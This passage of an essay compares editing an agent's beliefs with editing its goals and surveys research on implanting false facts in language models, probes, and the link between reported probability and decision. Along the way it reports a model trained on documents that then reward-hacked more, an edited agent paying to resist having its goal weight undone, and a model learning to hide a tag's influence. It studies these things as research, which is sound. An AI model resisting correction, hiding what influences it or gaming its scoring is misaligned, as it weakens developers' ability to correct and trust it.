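The agents also act differently when they can influence the event, a case the commenter had set aside. In that case, the false belief is the milder edit. The phone call to the inspectors was worth more than four times as much to the agent with a weight of 4 as to the agent with the false belief, and moving the zero of the utility scale turned the weighted agent's gain into a loss. A designer who can't be sure that the agent is unable to influence the event therefore has a reason to edit the belief.

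### Keeping related probabilities consistent

Armstrong's better argument was his worry about related probabilities, which a belief edit has to change to match and a goal edit leaves alone.

For example, an inspection is more likely when the inspectors' office is fully staffed. Suppose a careless designer sets the agent's probability of an inspection to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

| Probability | Before | After overwriting one number | After reweighting whole worlds |
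|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector comes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full staffing, given an inspection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Full staffing, given no inspection | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full staffing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

After the overwriting, the agent's probabilities are inconsistent. It assigns 0.5 to the office being fully staffed, but its other probabilities imply 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The agent will pay up to $0.45 for a ticket that pays $1 if the office is fully staffed and an inspector comes, and up to $0.20 for one that pays $1 if the office is fully staffed and no inspector comes. Together these pay the same as a single $1 ticket on full staffing, which the agent will sell for just over $0.50. A trader can sell it the pair, buy the single ticket and make almost $0.15 whatever happens. A botched belief edit therefore exposes the agent to a Dutch book, which putting a weight on an event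 never does.

The commenter's rule multiplies the probability of every world containing the event by the same factor. It produces the last column of the table, which contains no contradiction, so the rule settles the question for idealised agents.

The rule assumes that the agent has a probability for every world and that the designer can edit all of them. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, a blog post, points out that in a limited model of the world, changing one probability disturbs others. It adds that nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each one right separately. An agent can check a probability of 0.2 against its records of past inspections. If the designer had deliberately set the probability to 0.5, the same records would give the agent reason to doubt it, unless the agent thought it had private information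 about tomorrow. Editing the goal instead lets the agent keep its probabilities accurate through ordinary learning.

### What the agent reports

An honest agent with a weight of 4 answers 0.2 when asked how likely an inspection is, and an honest agent with the false belief answers 0.5. Over 250 working days, the first agent would predict 50 inspections and the second 125. The false belief would mislead anyone who used the agent's forecasts to plan staffing or set a budget, including other AI systems, while the weight affects only what the agent does. The weighted agent can also truthfully tell the manager that an inspection is unlikely but that it cares four times as much about how things go if one happens, and the manager can object.

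Sometimes the purpose of the edit is to make the model report something false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, mention earlier work that replaced a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A goal edit couldn't do this, because the model would still have the true information and could still be made to reveal it.

Editing a belief also means deceiving the agent. If the agent finds out, it may stop trusting its developers when they tell it something true.

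### Whether the edit lasts

Suppose each agent can turn itself back into the original agent before tomorrow. Neither would choose to. The weighted agent expects 4.8 if it stays as it is and prepares. Its restored self would not prepare, which is worth 3.2 by its present utilities. Losing a dollar in every outcome lowers its expected utility by 1.6, so it would pay up to $1 to avoid the change. The agent with the false belief expects 3 from preparing and 2 from not preparing, so it would also pay up to $1.

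The agent with the false belief and the agent with the weighted utilities may react differently to learning where the edit came from. Suppose each finds a log in which the designer recorded multiplying the first agent's odds, or the second agent's utilities, by 4 for safety reasons. In the strict theory, the agent with the false belief should ignore the log, because it would be the same whether or not an inspector was coming and so isn't evidence about the inspector. But a person who learned that a hunch came from a drug would normally give it up, and a real agent might check the origins of its beliefs in the same way. It would then divide its odds by 4 to undo the edit. The weighted agent finds no mistake to correct, since its original goals came from a designer too. This seems to me the best support for Armstrong's worry about stability.

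However, the stability of an edited goal can be a drawback if the designer later wants to undo the edit. The designer can undo a false belief by showing the agent the log and the inspection records, but no evidence will remove a weight from the agent's goal, and the agent would accept some loss to keep it.

Some goal edits are also precarious. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent that gets a compensating reward when its goal changes loses nothing by deleting the arrangement beforehand. A trivial benefit, such as a slightly faster program, could therefore lead it to do so.

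Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to let the agent keep a small fraction of what it earns under the new goal. In the London example, if somebody presses the button while the walker is on the direct route to Tower Bridge, he will earn £90 by going to St Paul's, and the payment brings this up to the £100 he would have earned at the bridge. If he may also keep 1% of the £90, he ends up with £100.90 after a press. This gives him a reason to keep the arrangement, but he would also pay up to 90 pence to have somebody press the button. The agent in their paper changes goals at a fixed time, so it has no button press to try to cause.

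### When new options appear

A belief about a state automatically applies to every action the agent could take in that state. A goal edit does so only if the designer weighted the event itself rather than a list of outcomes. Suppose the designer multiplied the values of passing and failing an inspection by 4, because those were the only possible results at the time. The warehouse can now hire a night crew to prepare after hours, which is worth 5 under the original utilities if an inspector comes and 3 if none does.

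| Agent | Prepare | Do not prepare | Hire the night crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| False belief of 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weight of 4 on everything that happens in an inspection | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Weight of 4 on passing and failing only | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The agent with the incomplete weight prepares in the ordinary way, while every other agent in the table, including the original, would hire the crew. Before the crew was available, it made exactly the same choices as the agent with the full weight. Designers who can't foresee an agent's options can make this kind of mistake more easily when editing goals than when editing beliefs.

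### Whether any fact settles which one the designer changed

Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* cited a statistics textbook by Bernardo and Smith for the view that costs and probabilities can be separated only arbitrarily. Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, leads to a similar view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes a version in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are close enough to what one would expect of a rational system that had them.

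While the warehouse agent can't influence inspections, two descriptions predict its bets and preparations equally well. In one, the agent gives an inspection a probability of 0.2 and cares four times as much about what happens if there is one. In the other, it gives an inspection a probability of 0.5. The descriptions contradict each other, so an interpretationist can't accept both. The interpretationist must either say there is no fact about which is correct or look at more of the agent's behaviour, such as its reports or what it does with a telephone.

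If there is nothing more to an agent's goals and beliefs than the choices they produce, people who think everyone ought to have the same goal could describe anyone with different values as factually mistaken and try to correct them. A commenter on Armstrong's post called this "value imperialism". Armstrong replied that values can't be redescribed as beliefs that easily, since turning an agent that maximises something complicated into one that minimises it would mean redefining the entire universe. He is right about reversals, because no belief makes an agent with the original goals want to fail an inspection. But if two people differ only in how much they care about certain possibilities, that difference can be described perfectly as a difference in beliefs, so the commenter's worry still applies to them.

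Other people would settle the question by looking inside the agent. They define a belief as an internal quantity that changes with evidence and that the agent uses for many purposes, whether or not it has anything at stake. By this definition, an agent with an edited utility table and an untouched probability table still believes the probability is 0.2, even if it never gets a telephone. The definition is easy to apply to a program with two tables, but in a neural network somebody first has to find the quantity.

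Some researchers who study idealised agents reject the distinction between goals and beliefs, and treat probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about a possible world. Suppose an agent chooses its whole plan in advance, including what to do after each possible observation. It scores a plan by multiplying how well the plan turns out in each world by a weight for that world, then adding up the results. The calculation is the same whether a weight is large because the world is likely or because the agent cares about it, so doubling the weight can be described as changing either the agent's beliefs or its goals. The agent also doesn't have to care most about the world it is actually in, so it could follow a plan that does well in other worlds but destroys the agent in this one.

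That is a good description of effective disbelief, where an agent knows that the button works but plans for the worlds where it doesn't. However, it leaves out how often inspections happen, which a manager needs to know to decide how many to budget for. Inspectors come on one day in five, however much an agent cares about inspection days.

A designer can choose an edit without deciding between these views. The designer knows which quantity the edit will change, and has to find out what else depends on it.

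### Implanting false facts in language models

Language models have no table of probabilities to edit, so researchers change their beliefs by further training. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models believe claims implanted this way. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in the model's instructions and editing particular parts of the network directly.

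Some tasks tested how far a belief spread by making the false fact matter only indirectly. For the false fact that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained models and the models with instructions usually worked from the false fact, unless it was absurd. Editing the network directly rarely had this effect.

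Armstrong's consistency problem came up in practice for Slocum and colleagues. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, either the length of the year changes or something else keeps it the same. Multiplying the weight of every world in which the fact is true by the same factor would help little, because a model may have no settled view of what such worlds are like. The researchers therefore had to pick one world for each fact, and they wrote several paragraphs describing it, with supporting background and consequences.

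They also ran a test similar to the one with the designer's log. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced belief in the false facts among the trained models, but greatly reduced it among models that had only read those facts in their instructions. Most of the trained models' false beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with six facts, letting the model Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

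The beliefs were firmer in some tasks than in others. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. An agent whose probability for a claim depends on the task doesn't have the single false belief that the equivalence requires.

Slocum and colleagues then used probes to examine the models' internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the two apart. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five earlier events. Even a successful probe might be responding to something other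 than disbelief, such as words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in normal text.

Training can also leave evidence in a model's internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject strongly biases this activity, and that one can work out the subject from the bias. An examiner might learn that a model had been trained on inspections, but couldn't tell from the subject alone whether the training had changed how likely the model thought inspections were or how much it cared about them.

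To avoid training a new model for every false fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many different facts. Each document was preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that the model would learn to believe whatever new fact they put there. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tag as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user asked whether it was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up the fact more often than a model trained separately on that fact.

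The results also show that an edit can affect more than intended. Training a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of this ability, but higher learning rates made it believe the false facts even when the tag was absent.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. They warn that this could teach it to keep quiet about the tag without making it believe the fact any more strongly. They are even more cautious about facts concerning the model's own situation, such as whether somebody is testing it, which are the ones safety researchers most want to change. They don't claim that the model believes these facts, because it might act on them only to go along with what it was told. In that case, a goal would produce the same behaviour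 as a false belief.

None of these experiments tests the equivalence itself. The researchers implanted beliefs and measured the effects, but they did not train a second model with the matching weight on its goals and compare the two.

### Whether reported probabilities match choices

If a model's reported probability has little to do with its decisions, it would be hard to say that training had changed its belief and not just its answers. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's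 answers. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. One reported probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

One part of the design resembles the warehouse example. In some prompts, a missed case carried four times the penalty of a false alarm. This puts a weight of 4 on the disease, which should lower the probability at which the model acts from 0.5 to 0.2. Other prompts stated the 20% threshold directly, or offered a bet that gained four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, began acting close to the intended threshold in all three versions. Weaker models had thresholds that varied with the wording and were often higher when the decision was a bet.

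Capable models can therefore apply a weight roughly as the theory requires when somebody describes it to them. Smolin and Wilder changed only the instructions about what to do with a belief. To test the equivalence, researchers would also have to keep the costs equal, multiply the model's odds by 4, and see whether it made the same choices.

They also found that a model's belief can vary from one run to the next. With two of the models, they generated several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. An implanted belief might likewise be strong in one conversation and weak in another.

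Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' reported probabilities omit information that their decisions reflect. They asked four models for probabilities and diagnoses in four medical tasks, with 200 cases each. If a reported probability contains all the model's information about a patient, adding its diagnostic decision should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. Adding the decision did improve predictions in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the gains were small for the strongest models. The average improvement was about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

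This test makes no assumption about what the model values, so it can't detect a weight. An agent that reports 0.2 and acts on a weight of 4 would pass, and so would one that reports and acts on 0.5, because neither agent's decision adds information beyond its report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's preferences could vary with the evidence about a patient, nobody could distinguish them from beliefs by observation, so they count anything in its decisions that tracks the illness as belief.

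### Training that changes both

Developers also use synthetic documents to change models' goals. Anthropic trained its Claude models on documents consistent with the principles it wants them to follow, then on examples of good answers and on simulated tasks with rewards. Each step reduced bad behaviour in test scenarios that differed from the training.

A document that only states facts can have a similar effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it, but did not demonstrate it. Afterwards, the model exploited such flaws more often or less often, depending on the texts. Training on claims about Claude would seem to be a belief edit, but the model's behaviour changed as one would expect from a goal edit.

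Changes in opinion can spread to other topics as well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected the models' results on a test of gender bias.

A developer who trains a network on documents doesn't choose directly between editing the goal and editing the belief, because the same documents may change the model's beliefs, its goals, or both. To find out which changed, the developer has to test the model's reports and its choices separately, including some choices where the model can influence the event the belief is about.
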